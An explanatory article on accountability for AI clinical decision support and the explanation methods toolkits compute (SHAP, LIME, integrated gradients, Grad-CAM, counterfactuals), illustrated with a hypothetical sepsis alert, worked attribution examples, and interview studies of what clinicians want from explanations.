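# Explainability toolkits and accountability for AI decision support in clinical practice

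## What does accountable use of AI decision support mean?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, while the clinician makes the decision. The first programs date from the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) recounts that they were slow, connected badly with other hospital systems and seldom left academic medicine, but already raised the question of who would be at fault when a doctor followed advice that nobody could fully explain. By 2013, an estimated 41% of American hospitals with electronic health records also had decision support.

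The oldest kind of decision support runs on rules that people wrote. If a doctor orders a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes, a warning appears. Anyone who doubts the warning can look up the rule and the guideline behind it. Most tools are still rule-based, according to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, a guide for hospital staff who oversee antibiotic use.

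Predictive models instead use an algorithm to fit a formula to the records of thousands of past patients. The formula then turns a new patient's data into a probability, such as the chance that the patient can come off a ventilator within the hour. Image classifiers do the same with pixels, and might output a 90% probability that a scan contains a tumour. Language-model assistants, which *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses* counts as a recent addition to decision support, take in text and write a list of possible diagnoses or a plan in ordinary prose.

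McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) give two reasons in *Artificial intelligence explainability* why people call these later kinds of model opaque, or "black boxes". The models are often too complex for a person to inspect. Even someone who could inspect one might not understand it, because its internal structure need not match the features a doctor would use. Some learned models, such as a short decision tree, are simple enough to read. Opacity also depends on the person, since an engineer may understand parts of a model that the ward doctor has no way of seeing.

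Explanations matter even when a model performs well, because accuracy alone doesn't show a doctor how much each input influences the predictions. McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks on 1,839 intensive-care admissions to predict readiness for weaning from a ventilator. One was 86.5% accurate and the other 87.1%. Feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in a prediction, assigned age and gender near-zero importance in one network and clearly higher importance in the other.

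### A sepsis alert for a patient who looks well

In a hypothetical case, a doctor covering a surgical ward receives an alert at two in the morning. A predictive model that the hospital bought from a developer has put one patient's risk of sepsis above the threshold the hospital chose. The patient had a bowel operation two days ago, but he has no fever and speaks in full sentences. A short list below the alert shows the inputs that supposedly raised the score, with a high lactate (a blood marker that often rises in severe illness) at the top.

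Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. Septic shock, its most severe form, kills more than 40% of the hospital patients who have it (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020, *Artificial intelligence in health care*). A doctor who waits after a correct sepsis alert loses hours that matter, but acting on a false one gives the patient unnecessary antibiotics and fluids, either of which can do harm.

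When a clinician and an AI system disagree, it is not obvious which to believe. Habli and colleagues discuss a related system, the AI Clinician, a prototype for treating sepsis. Every four hours, it recommends doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs based on 48 items in the patient's record. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient already has too much fluid when the record does not show it, and can dismiss an implausible blood result as a probable sampling error. But software does not get distracted, and busy clinicians tend to leave a treatment unchanged after the patient's condition has changed.

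Clinicians can also rely on AI advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on a suggestion because an automated system made it. Alert fatigue, which Sutton and colleagues describe, has the opposite effect, because clinicians who see too many trivial warnings dismiss the important ones too. A hospital wants appropriate reliance, meaning that clinicians follow the advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

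Habli and colleagues think the doctor must either form her own opinion from scratch, in which case the system has added little, or accept its advice blindly. This seems overstated, since an alert that brings a doctor to the bedside at night has added something even if she then makes up her own mind. But it does show why people want explanations, which they hope will let them examine the grounds for the advice without redoing all the work.

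### Accountability as a relation

Suppose the doctor decides to wait, and by noon the patient is in intensive care. Most people would say that someone should be accountable. Most writers on algorithms now borrow their definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who was writing about the institutions of the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

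Giving an account usually involves three stages, and the sepsis case has all of them. At a review meeting, the doctor reports what she saw on the ward, what the screen displayed and what she did. Her colleagues then ask whether she repeated the lactate test and why she set the alert aside. Finally, they judge her conduct, and may find that she acted reasonably or refer her to a disciplinary body.

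Some scholars hold that reporting and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens sides with those who also require at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, and they can be favourable.

The definition is deliberately narrow. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which is what people mean when they praise an organisation for being open and fair. A hospital that advertises "accountable AI" may mean only the virtue. The mechanism is easier to check because we can ask who must answer, to whom, and what happens if the answer is poor.

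It also helps to keep three neighbouring ideas apart from it:

- **Transparency** means that information is available. If the hospital publishes the alert's error rate and no particular body has to examine it, there is transparency and no accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports the view of Bovens's followers that transparency and explainability are necessary for accountability but do not amount to it. Whether explainability really is necessary is a matter of dispute.
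- **Responsibility**, in the moral sense, concerns who deserves praise or blame. Many philosophers require that the person had control over the action and understood it well enough. Habli and colleagues argue that AI advice weakens both conditions, since the doctor can neither steer the model's calculation nor see how it reached its result. They use "responsibility" and "accountability" interchangeably, but the two can come apart. The doctor may have to answer to the review meeting and leave it without blame.
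- **Legal liability** is exposure to compensation or punishment under the law. It is one possible consequence among several, and a person can be morally at fault without being liable, or liable without being at fault.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, found that writing on hospital AI often confuses legal liability, the treating clinician's duties, the hospital's governance and the vendor's obligations, and that all four are poorly specified. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls the result an "accountability vacuum". The term means that, although laws may apply, nobody has clearly assigned the work of validating, monitoring and correcting these systems, or the people assigned that work do not do it consistently.

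### Who owes an account to whom

Bovens observes that public bodies face "many eyes", meaning that they answer to several forums at once, each with its own standards. The forums face the reverse problem of "many hands", where so many people contributed to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Both problems apply to the sepsis alert.

| Who must answer | To whom | A likely question | What may follow |
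|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Patient and family | Why did you wait after the alert? | Lost trust, a formal complaint |
| Doctor | Colleagues, professional tribunal | Did your assessment meet the standard of the profession? | Advice, retraining, limits on practice |
| Hospital | Patient, regulator | Why this product and this threshold? Who checked it on your own patients? | Orders to change or stop its use |
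| Developer | Hospital, regulator | Whose records did you train it on? Which failures did you know about? | A lost contract, withdrawal from the market |
| Any of the three | Court | Who breached a duty, and did the breach cause the harm? | Compensation or penalties |

The software is not in the first column because it cannot face consequences. It is less clear where the patient belongs. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues that the pairing of actor and forum leaves out the people an algorithm harms, and adds the public as a third party, often with a court as arbiter. The original pairing may still cover a hospital patient, who can question the doctor and judge her answer. He cannot discipline her, but Bovens allows for forums, such as an ombudsman, whose findings another body enforces.

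When several people contribute to a patient's harm, medicine has traditionally singled out individuals. A tribunal tries to establish how far one physician's performance fell short. This works less well when a developer's choice of training data and a hospital committee's choice of threshold have shaped the decision before it reaches the ward. Opinion has only partly shifted. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, thirteen papers converged on the clinician remaining responsible, while two pointed out that vendors, implementers and workflow designers increasingly shape the decision. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British interview study, a doctor who signs the treatment orders asked of wrong advice from an AI, "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" Some cardiologists in *Ethically aligning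 a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* hesitated to take responsibility for a tool whose workings they could not see, though most people in that study thought healthcare professionals should bear full responsibility.

### Four jobs for an explanation

The people in the table want different things from an explanation. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort these by role: a doctor needs help with a decision, an auditor wants to assess fairness and compliance, and a patient wants to understand or contest what happened. McDermid and colleagues describe the purposes in more detail, from confidence in a single prediction to compliance with regulation. Where accountability for a patient's care is at stake, these purposes reduce to four.

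An explanation should let the clinician check the advice. Suppose lactate is first in the list of factors under an alert. If the doctor suspects a spoiled sample, she can repeat the test, and a normal second result gives her a reason to discount the alert. She has to do this within minutes. Strictly speaking, this checking comes before accountability, which looks back at conduct, but a doctor who expects to be questioned about her decision later has a motive to check the advice first.

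It should also help people justify a decision to others. The doctor may need to show her colleagues that she had a reason to override the alert, and the hospital may need to show a regulator why it trusted the model.

The patient should be able to contest a decision. Suppose the doctor had treated him, he had reacted badly to the antibiotic, and the explanation listed an immune disorder he has never had. He could then contest the decision by pointing to that error.

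Finally, investigators should be able to reconstruct errors. To do so, they need records of what the AI computed and what the doctor saw. *Accountability Capture* (2025) points out that, on Bovens's model, any record-keeping can support accountability if it helps an actor give an account to a forum.

Software explanations are weakest at justifying decisions. McDermid and colleagues stress that explanation methods describe how a model produced its output but do not supply good reasons for acting on it. For example, "Lactate contributed most to the score" only describes how the score was produced. The developer and the doctor have to explain in their own words whether lactate deserved that weight and whether waiting was sensible.

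### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation can look excellent and still be wrong about the model. Suppose most of the tumour scans used to train an image classifier came from a cancer centre whose scanner prints a small label in the corner, and the classifier learned to detect tumours by relying on the label. The label is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no sound medical link to it. A radiologist then opens a scan that has both a tumour and a label, along with a saliency map, which colours the regions that supposedly mattered.

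Suppose a label in the corner of an image drove a model's output, but the explanation map highlights the tumour. The map is plausible because it agrees with what a clinician would expect. It is not faithful, because faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the output. A map that highlighted the corner would be faithful but implausible. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, uses nearly the same example to distinguish the two, but calls faithfulness "fidelity".

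*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) describes a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that seemed to identify high-risk patients from their X-rays. It performed far worse at other hospitals because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for intensive-care patients.

An explanation is useful if it helps its reader do a stated task better, which is a separate property from being faithful or plausible. The map of the corner is useful to a radiologist deciding whether to trust the classifier, because it reveals the shortcut. The map of the tumour could falsely reassure the radiologist about a model that may fail on the next scan without a label. Even a faithful and plausible map is of no use if it only circles a tumour the radiologist had already found.

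A plausible but unfaithful explanation is the most worrying kind for accountability, because it would encourage automation bias in the clinician checking the advice and lead an investigator to the wrong cause. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) suggests that such an explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

Unfortunately, plausibility is the easiest of the three to measure, because an evaluator can compare the coloured region with an expert's outline of the tumour. There is no such reference for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies that can give different results. Measuring usefulness requires a study in which clinicians do the task with and without the explanation.

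Lago and colleagues recommend testing plausibility first, then faithfulness, and only then bringing in clinicians, which saves the clinicians' time. But evaluators who follow this order might drop a method for seeming implausible before they test whether it is faithful to the model. For example, a method that correctly pointed to the scanner label in the tumour classifier above would fail the plausibility test.

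## What do explainability toolkits compute?

An explainability toolkit is a software package that produces explanations of a model's outputs. Such a toolkit would usually produce the list of factors under the sepsis alert. It takes the finished model and the patient's data, and computes a simpler account of how the two led to the score. The explanation is called post hoc because it is computed after the model has given its output. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, also use two terms that recur throughout the field. A local explanation concerns one prediction for one patient, and a model-agnostic method works on any kind of model.

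Brown and colleagues ran three methods on one neural network, which estimates whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. They had trained it on 284,302 admissions, with 55 features per patient. The first method scored how much each measurement raised the risk. The second described changes that would have taken the patient below the threshold for high risk. The third gave a rule listing measurements that together were enough to keep the patient above that threshold. All three results can be correct for the same prediction because each method computes something different.

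### Shapley values (SHAP)

SHAP is a standard method for explaining risk scores like the one behind the sepsis alert. It calculates how much each input moved this patient's prediction away from the average prediction for a comparison group. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on a method from game theory for fairly dividing money that several players earned together, when what each player adds depends on who is already playing. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the sum to be divided is the gap between this patient's prediction and the group's average.

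Imagine that we know nothing about the patient. Our best guess at the model's output is then the group average. We now reveal the inputs one at a time and note how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of a step depends on the order, so we repeat this for every possible order and take the average. For an input *i*, the result is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

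Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any set of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the expected output when we know only the inputs in *S*. The term in square brackets is the change in expected output from adding *i* to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose the sepsis model has only two inputs, lactate and blood pressure, and estimates our patient's risk at 0.60. The table gives the expected risk at each stage, first with ordinary ward patients as the comparison group and then with intensive-care patients.

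| What we know about the patient | Ward patients | Intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Lactate only | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Blood pressure only | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

We can reveal two inputs in two orders. Among ward patients, lactate adds 0.20 if we reveal it first (from 0.10 to 0.30) and 0.40 if we reveal it second (from 0.20 to 0.60), an average of 0.30. Blood pressure adds 0.10 if we reveal it first and 0.30 if we reveal it second, an average of 0.20. The two attributions sum to 0.50, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.60.

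Each input adds more when it is added second because the two reinforce each other. Alone, lactate would add 0.20 and blood pressure 0.10, but together they add 0.50. The remaining 0.20 comes from the combination, and the formula splits it evenly between them. A doctor who reads "lactate 0.30, blood pressure 0.20" can't tell that two-fifths of the rise comes from having both abnormalities at once.

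In the intensive-care column, lactate adds 0.05 in either order and blood pressure adds 0.15. Blood pressure now ranks first, although the patient, the model and the prediction of 0.60 are unchanged.

The order reverses because an attribution measures how far an input sets the patient apart from the comparison group. High lactate is unusual on an ordinary ward, so learning about it changes our expectation a lot. If nearly everyone in intensive care has high lactate, the average of 0.40 already includes its effect, and learning that this patient has it too adds little. Low blood pressure may be less common there, and if so, it still distinguishes him.

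The effect is easiest to see in a model that is just a weighted sum. If the inputs are independent, Lundberg and Lee show that the attribution for an input is then

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - E[x_j])$$

which is the model's weight for the input, times the difference between the patient's value and the group's average. A new comparison group changes the average and leaves the weight alone.

Both lists are correct, but one explains why the patient is at higher risk than a typical ward patient, and the other why he is at higher risk than a typical intensive-care patient. The doctor on a surgical ward presumably wants the comparison with ward patients, but a list of factors alone doesn't show her which comparison group was used. If she tells the review meeting that she discounted the alert because it rested mainly on lactate and a repeat test came back normal, her account depends partly on a comparison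 group that someone else chose, perhaps years earlier.

In the SHAP software library, the comparison group is called background data, and a developer normally supplies it. The library sometimes uses only a sample of that data. Since version 0.52.0, it has logged a message when it does so (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026), but the message reaches the developer, not staff on the ward.

Lundberg and Lee also prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions and the group average sum exactly to the prediction. An absent input gets zero. And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its attribution doesn't fall. This is an advantage over methods with arbitrary weights. But the proof takes the values *v(S)* as given, so a developer cannot use it to choose a comparison group.

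Computing *v(S)* requires further assumptions. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from the background data and averages the results. The usual shortcut treats the inputs as independent, so it may combine our patient's very low blood pressure with a healthy person's heart rate and include in the average the model's output for a patient who could hardly exist. A model with 55 inputs also has about 36 quadrillion subsets of them, so general-purpose versions of SHAP evaluate a sample of subsets and estimate the rest, which means the figures on the screen are estimates even when they have two decimal places.

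### Local surrogate models (LIME)

LIME explains a model's output for one case by fitting a formula simple enough to read, a weighted sum of a few inputs, that matches the model as closely as possible on similar cases. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with the example of a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

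The method has five steps:

1. Divide the case into pieces that a person would recognise, such as symptoms, words in a note or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies by removing pieces at random. In an image, this means greying out patches.
3. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few pieces to the recorded outputs, and show its weights to the user.

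In the last step, the software looks for the simple formula *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z)\bigr]^2$$

where *f* is the original model, *z* is an altered copy and *π(z)* is the copy's closeness to the original case. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 copies. An image classifier took about ten minutes, which would be too slow for a doctor with an alert in front of her.

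LIME assumes that the model behaves roughly like a weighted sum near the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that this assumption can fail, and that there may then be no faithful explanation of this form. In the two-input sepsis model, for example, a weighted sum of lactate and blood pressure has no term for their combined effect. The way the input is divided into pieces can also hide the reason for a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which can't be explained by removing patches of the image. A medical classifier that relied on the overall contrast of one hospital's scanner would raise the same problem. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the simple formula fits and showing the user the result.

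Because the copies are random, two runs on the same patient can produce different lists. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this randomness, since distant copies count for little, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) reports that simple local models can give widely varying estimates of importance even when there is only one input. Lundberg and Lee write that LIME belongs to the same mathematical family as SHAP but sets its weights by rule of thumb, so its attributions need not sum to the prediction. If a hospital wants to know later what the doctor saw, it should store the original list, since rerunning LIME may give a different one.

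### Gradient-based saliency maps

A scan can contain a million pixels, and removing them in different combinations takes a long time. For a neural network, it is faster to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if one input changed very slightly. Software can compute the gradient for every pixel at once and display the results as a saliency map.

The plain gradient can seriously understate an input's contribution to a prediction. Suppose that predicted risk climbs as lactate rises to 4 and then levels off. For a patient with a lactate of 6, a slight change in lactate doesn't change the predicted risk, so the gradient is zero. An explanation based on the gradient would therefore give lactate no credit, even though lactate is the reason for the high score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a similar mathematical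 example and proposes integrated gradients as the remedy.

Integrated gradients answers the question of how each input contributed as the case moved from a neutral starting point to its actual values. The user first picks that starting point, the baseline, which is often a completely black image. The software changes the baseline into the real image in small equal steps and computes the gradients at each one. It then averages them and multiplies the result by the total change in the pixel:

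$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *x* is the real image, *x′* is the baseline and *F* is the network. In the lactate example, the path from a normal value to 6 passes through the range where risk was still rising, so lactate receives attribution. The attributions sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of that difference, and they advise developers to check that the two are close.

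"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applies its method, integrated gradients, to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The highlighted pixels fell on what seemed to be lesions. The edges of the lesions counted towards the grade and their interiors counted against it, so the paper concludes that the network focused on the boundary.

The baseline has the same role here as the comparison group in SHAP. Brown and colleagues used the median of 100 randomly chosen training cases, so their attributions compare each patient with a fairly typical one. A black image is harder to justify as a baseline in medicine. The formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so black pixels would always get an attribution of zero. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, and a dark area where there should be lung is a sign of a collapsed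 lung. With a black baseline, the map could leave out the dark area that led to a correct diagnosis.

Even with the same baseline, two respectable methods can divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs have a baseline of 0, and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the first input with the entire output, because only that input limited the output. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

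#### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces the coloured overlays that often accompany image classifiers. They show which regions of the image raised the score for a particular diagnosis. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) designed the method for convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of filters. Each filter produces a grid, called a feature map, that records where its pattern appears in the image.

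The software takes the feature maps from the last layer that preserves position. For each map, it computes how the diagnosis score would change if each value rose, then averages these changes over the grid to get one weight. It adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the result to cover the original image.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe the result as coarse. In two common networks the grid is 14 by 14, so it covers a whole chest X-ray with 196 cells, and a small nodule may fill only part of one. They also set negative values to zero, which removes any region that counted against the diagnosis. They did this to locate objects in photographs, where such regions probably belong to some other object, but a radiologist might well want to know what counted against cancer.

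Both kinds of map show which part of an image mattered, but not what in that part mattered. A bright patch over the lower lung could mean that the network responded to pneumonia or to a tube lying there. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that attribution does not show how inputs interact or what logic the network uses. Separate tests are needed to establish whether a particular map is faithful to the network at all.

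### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ in the input for the output to change. For the sepsis alert, it might be "if the lactate had been 2.1 and everything else the same, there would have been no alert". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* proposed such statements largely for people affected by a decision, who can use them to check their data or contest the result without understanding the model.

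To find a counterfactual, the software searches for an altered patient *x′* who is as close as possible to the real patient *x* but gets a chosen output *y′*. It minimises

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises missing the chosen output, and the second penalises distance from the real patient. The software raises *λ* until the output is close enough to the chosen one. To measure distance, the paper recommends dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This favours answers that change only one or two inputs.

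The paper tested counterfactuals on a network that predicts diabetes from eight facts about a patient. One woman's counterfactual was that her risk score would have been about 0.5 if her insulin level two hours into the test had been 154.3. Another woman's counterfactual changed both her glucose and her insulin.

The results depend heavily on how distance is measured. On a second dataset, about law students, a cruder measure produced a negative grade average and fractional values for race. Images are harder still, because the smallest change that flips an image classifier is often too faint for a person to notice and gives a radiologist no useful information. CoMTE, the method Brown and colleagues used, avoids impossible values by taking values from real patients. It replaces as few features as it can with those from a sample of 100 training cases to bring the risk below the threshold. The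 resulting combination may still be one that no patient would have.

One prediction usually has several counterfactuals. For example, either a lower lactate or a higher blood pressure might have prevented a sepsis alert. If the screen shows only the lactate counterfactual, the patient may never learn that a faulty blood-pressure reading was equally good grounds for an objection. The paper makes the same point about discrimination. A counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that race affected the score, but race may have affected the score even if the counterfactual shown leaves it unchanged.

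Rule-based explanations do nearly the reverse, stating which conditions are enough to keep the output unchanged. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the rule combined a lactate above 1.4, a breathing rate above 20, a heart rate above 92 and inspired oxygen above the level in ordinary air. While these conditions held, changes to the patient's other measurements were unlikely to bring the risk below the threshold.

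### Similar cases

Example-based explanations show the user other patients instead of numbers. One version represents each case as a list of numbers, often taken from inside the model, and finds similar training cases by returning those whose numbers are closest to the current patient's. Another version estimates which training cases most influenced the model towards this output.

Some toolkits explain a prediction by showing the training cases nearest to the current one, which could tell a radiologist something that a saliency map might not. If the ten nearest scans all have the same scanner label in the corner, for example, the classifier may be relying on the label. However, the explanation assumes that the distance measure captures what matters to the model, and two patients can be close by that measure but have little in common medically. The toolkit also needs the training records,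 which a hospital that bought its model may not have.

### The toolkits and their upkeep

Several free libraries package these methods. A library that is not maintained may stop working with newer models, and its errors may go unfixed. The SHAP library is actively maintained. Its developers released version 0.52.0 on 28 May 2026, according to the release notes, and they also test the library against pre-release versions of Python 3.15, the programming language it runs on. The May release corrected several calculation errors, including one that affected how some models handled missing values on graphics processors.

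Captum works with neural networks built with PyTorch, a common programming framework. Its *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* page lists integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, several forms of SHAP and tools for finding similar or influential training cases. Anaconda's *captum* page shows an update in April 2026, though the developers have retired Captum Insights, the library's visual interface. Captum is mainly for model developers and researchers, and its one example of an explanation for an ordinary user is about a film recommendation.

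InterpretML began at Microsoft Research, and the project released version 0.7.7 in March 2026 (InterpretML, 2026). The toolkit can explain other models and also train its own, called the Explainable Boosting Machine. CRAN's *Package {interpret}* (2026) describes this as an interpretable model, which would need no post hoc explanation.

Alibi, from the company Seldon, has developed more slowly. *Alibi Explain* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2021) describes a library for tables, text and images, and Seldon later added explanations based on similar cases. DepScope's *alibi* page still lists version 0.9.6, from April 2024, as current, although Ecosyste.ms records a change to the code in September 2025. The Alibi (2024) release notes record a switch from an open-source licence to the Business Source License, which generally restricts commercial use in live systems, so a hospital or vendor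 should check the terms. The maintenance status of AI Explainability 360, a similar collection from IBM, is unconfirmed.

Few clinicians would use these libraries directly, so someone has to build an interface on top. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, built a dashboard and a chat assistant for the same heart-disease model. In the chat assistant, a language model turns the clinician's question into a request for SHAP values, a counterfactual or a "what-if" test with one value changed. The results appear in fixed templates and never reach the language model, so it cannot distort them. This differs from asking a language model to explain its own medical advice.

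The choice of explanation method can change which factors the clinician sees. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) prepared a case in which a model had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate. They used two methods to generate the three main factors behind the prediction. The top factor from the first method was the vital sign that later set off the ward's alarm. None of the three factors from the second method matched it.

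### What an attribution cannot supply

Attributions do not show whether the prediction is correct. Shapley values divide up the model's output, so lactate would get its 0.30 whether or not the patient had sepsis. If the laboratory had mixed up two blood samples, the list would not reveal the error. Rahman and colleagues warn that post hoc methods can offer convincing justifications for wrong predictions. To judge whether the model is likely to be right, the doctor needs to know its error rate among similar patients and examine this patient herself.

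An attribution also doesn't show that an input causes the disease. A high lactate is usually a result of severe illness, and the model relies on it because the two tend to occur together. In one counterfactual from Brown and colleagues, the patient's predicted risk would have been lower with a slower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less supplementary oxygen. Sicker patients get more oxygen, so the model associates oxygen with higher risk. A doctor who turned the oxygen down might lower the predicted risk while harming the patient. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* states that its method uses no causal model, and suggests that doctors who are choosing a treatment may need one.

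The doctor also has to decide for herself what to do next. Whether to give antibiotics depends on how much harm a delay would do, how the patient might react to the drug and what he wants. The calculation that ranked lactate first includes none of these factors.

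## What do clinicians want from an explanation?

Researchers have mostly tackled this question by asking clinicians. In 2019, Tonekaboni and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging whether a clinician will trust an explanation: it should present information that suits the clinical setting, help with the next decision about the patient, and let the clinician check whether the tool behaves consistently. Shulha's *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2024) used these criteria to design a chest X-ray tool in Montreal. Also in 2019, Cai and colleagues' *Hello AI* examined what medical practitioners need when they start working with an AI system. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a user study in nephrology and obstetrics, cites it.

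The studies from 2025 and 2026 are small, typically with 10 to 40 participants, and most used prototypes or sample cases. Even so, clinicians in several countries ask for much the same things, including some that no explanation method produces.

### Evidence from similar patients

Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in Dutch academic and specialist hospitals. Most of the clinicians wanted to know whether the patient in front of them resembled the patients in the training data. They asked where the records came from, how many there were and whom the developers had left out. One worried that busy doctors would overlook exclusions, such as pregnancy or a body mass index over 30.

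Using a model on the wrong patients can cause harm. Mingels and colleagues give the example of INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning after treatment. When people used it to choose a patient's first treatment, which its developers had not intended, it led to inadequate recommendations. A list of factors would not have warned them, because SHAP produces an equally tidy list for a patient unlike anyone in the training data.

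Evidence of accuracy also mattered to the 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed about a tool that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Nine linked their trust to evidence and clinical usefulness. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. When two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert, few participants minded, provided the alert was correct. However, Rahman and colleagues showed them only correct alerts. In practice, clinicians do not yet know whether an alert is correct, so conflicting reasons might matter more to them.

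Staff who use a tool every day seem to want both a clear view of its inputs and evidence that it helps patients. *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm (CARES-ML)* (Thai, 2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and clinicians at Singapore General Hospital, which has used CARES-ML since 2023 to predict death within 30 days of surgery and long stays in intensive care. Staff trusted the tool less because they could not see its inputs clearly and had little evidence that it improved patients' outcomes.

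### Fit with clinical reasoning

Clinicians trust an explanation more when it matches their own thinking. Twelve of the 14 participants in Rahman and colleagues' study raised this point. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports the same finding among 15 German cardiovascular staff. Each participant saw one patient's predicted risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure, with three explanations of it. Ten participants said the SHAP chart agreed with their own assessment. One cardiologist was pleased to see NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, at the top.

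But an explanation that only repeats what a clinician already knows adds little. Ten of the 15 thought a rule based on two blood values was too simple to be very useful, and one objected, "I don't need the AI to restate it." The Singaporean staff similarly thought their tool was promising for ambiguous cases but added little in routine ones.

One clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would open an explanation only after disagreeing with the prediction. This saves time, but if the clinician and the model make the same mistake, nobody looks at the explanation. Agreement with clinical reasoning also shows only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model.

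Some clinicians prefer to test a model themselves. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Dutch interviews in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* and describe one clinician's method of entering an unusually fit 80-year-old's age as 70 to see how the output changed. This shows directly how the model responds to age, but the clinician is still assuming that a fit 80-year-old will respond to treatment like a 70-year-old.

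### Uncertainty and next steps

Six participants in Rahman and colleagues' study wanted to know how certain a prediction was and whether it might be biased. One doctor asked for "shades of confidence" and suggested confidence intervals. In the Dutch study, it was the AI experts who suggested showing an uncertainty band, so that clinicians could recognise patients for whom the model was less reliable.

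Clinicians also want context for the number. A German cardiologist said a risk of 83% meant little alone, but a tenfold rise would be a reason to call the patient immediately. A heart failure nurse wanted the chart to include normal ranges. Four participants criticised the rule-based explanation because it placed the patient in a band from 67% to 100%, which is too wide to show who needs attention first.

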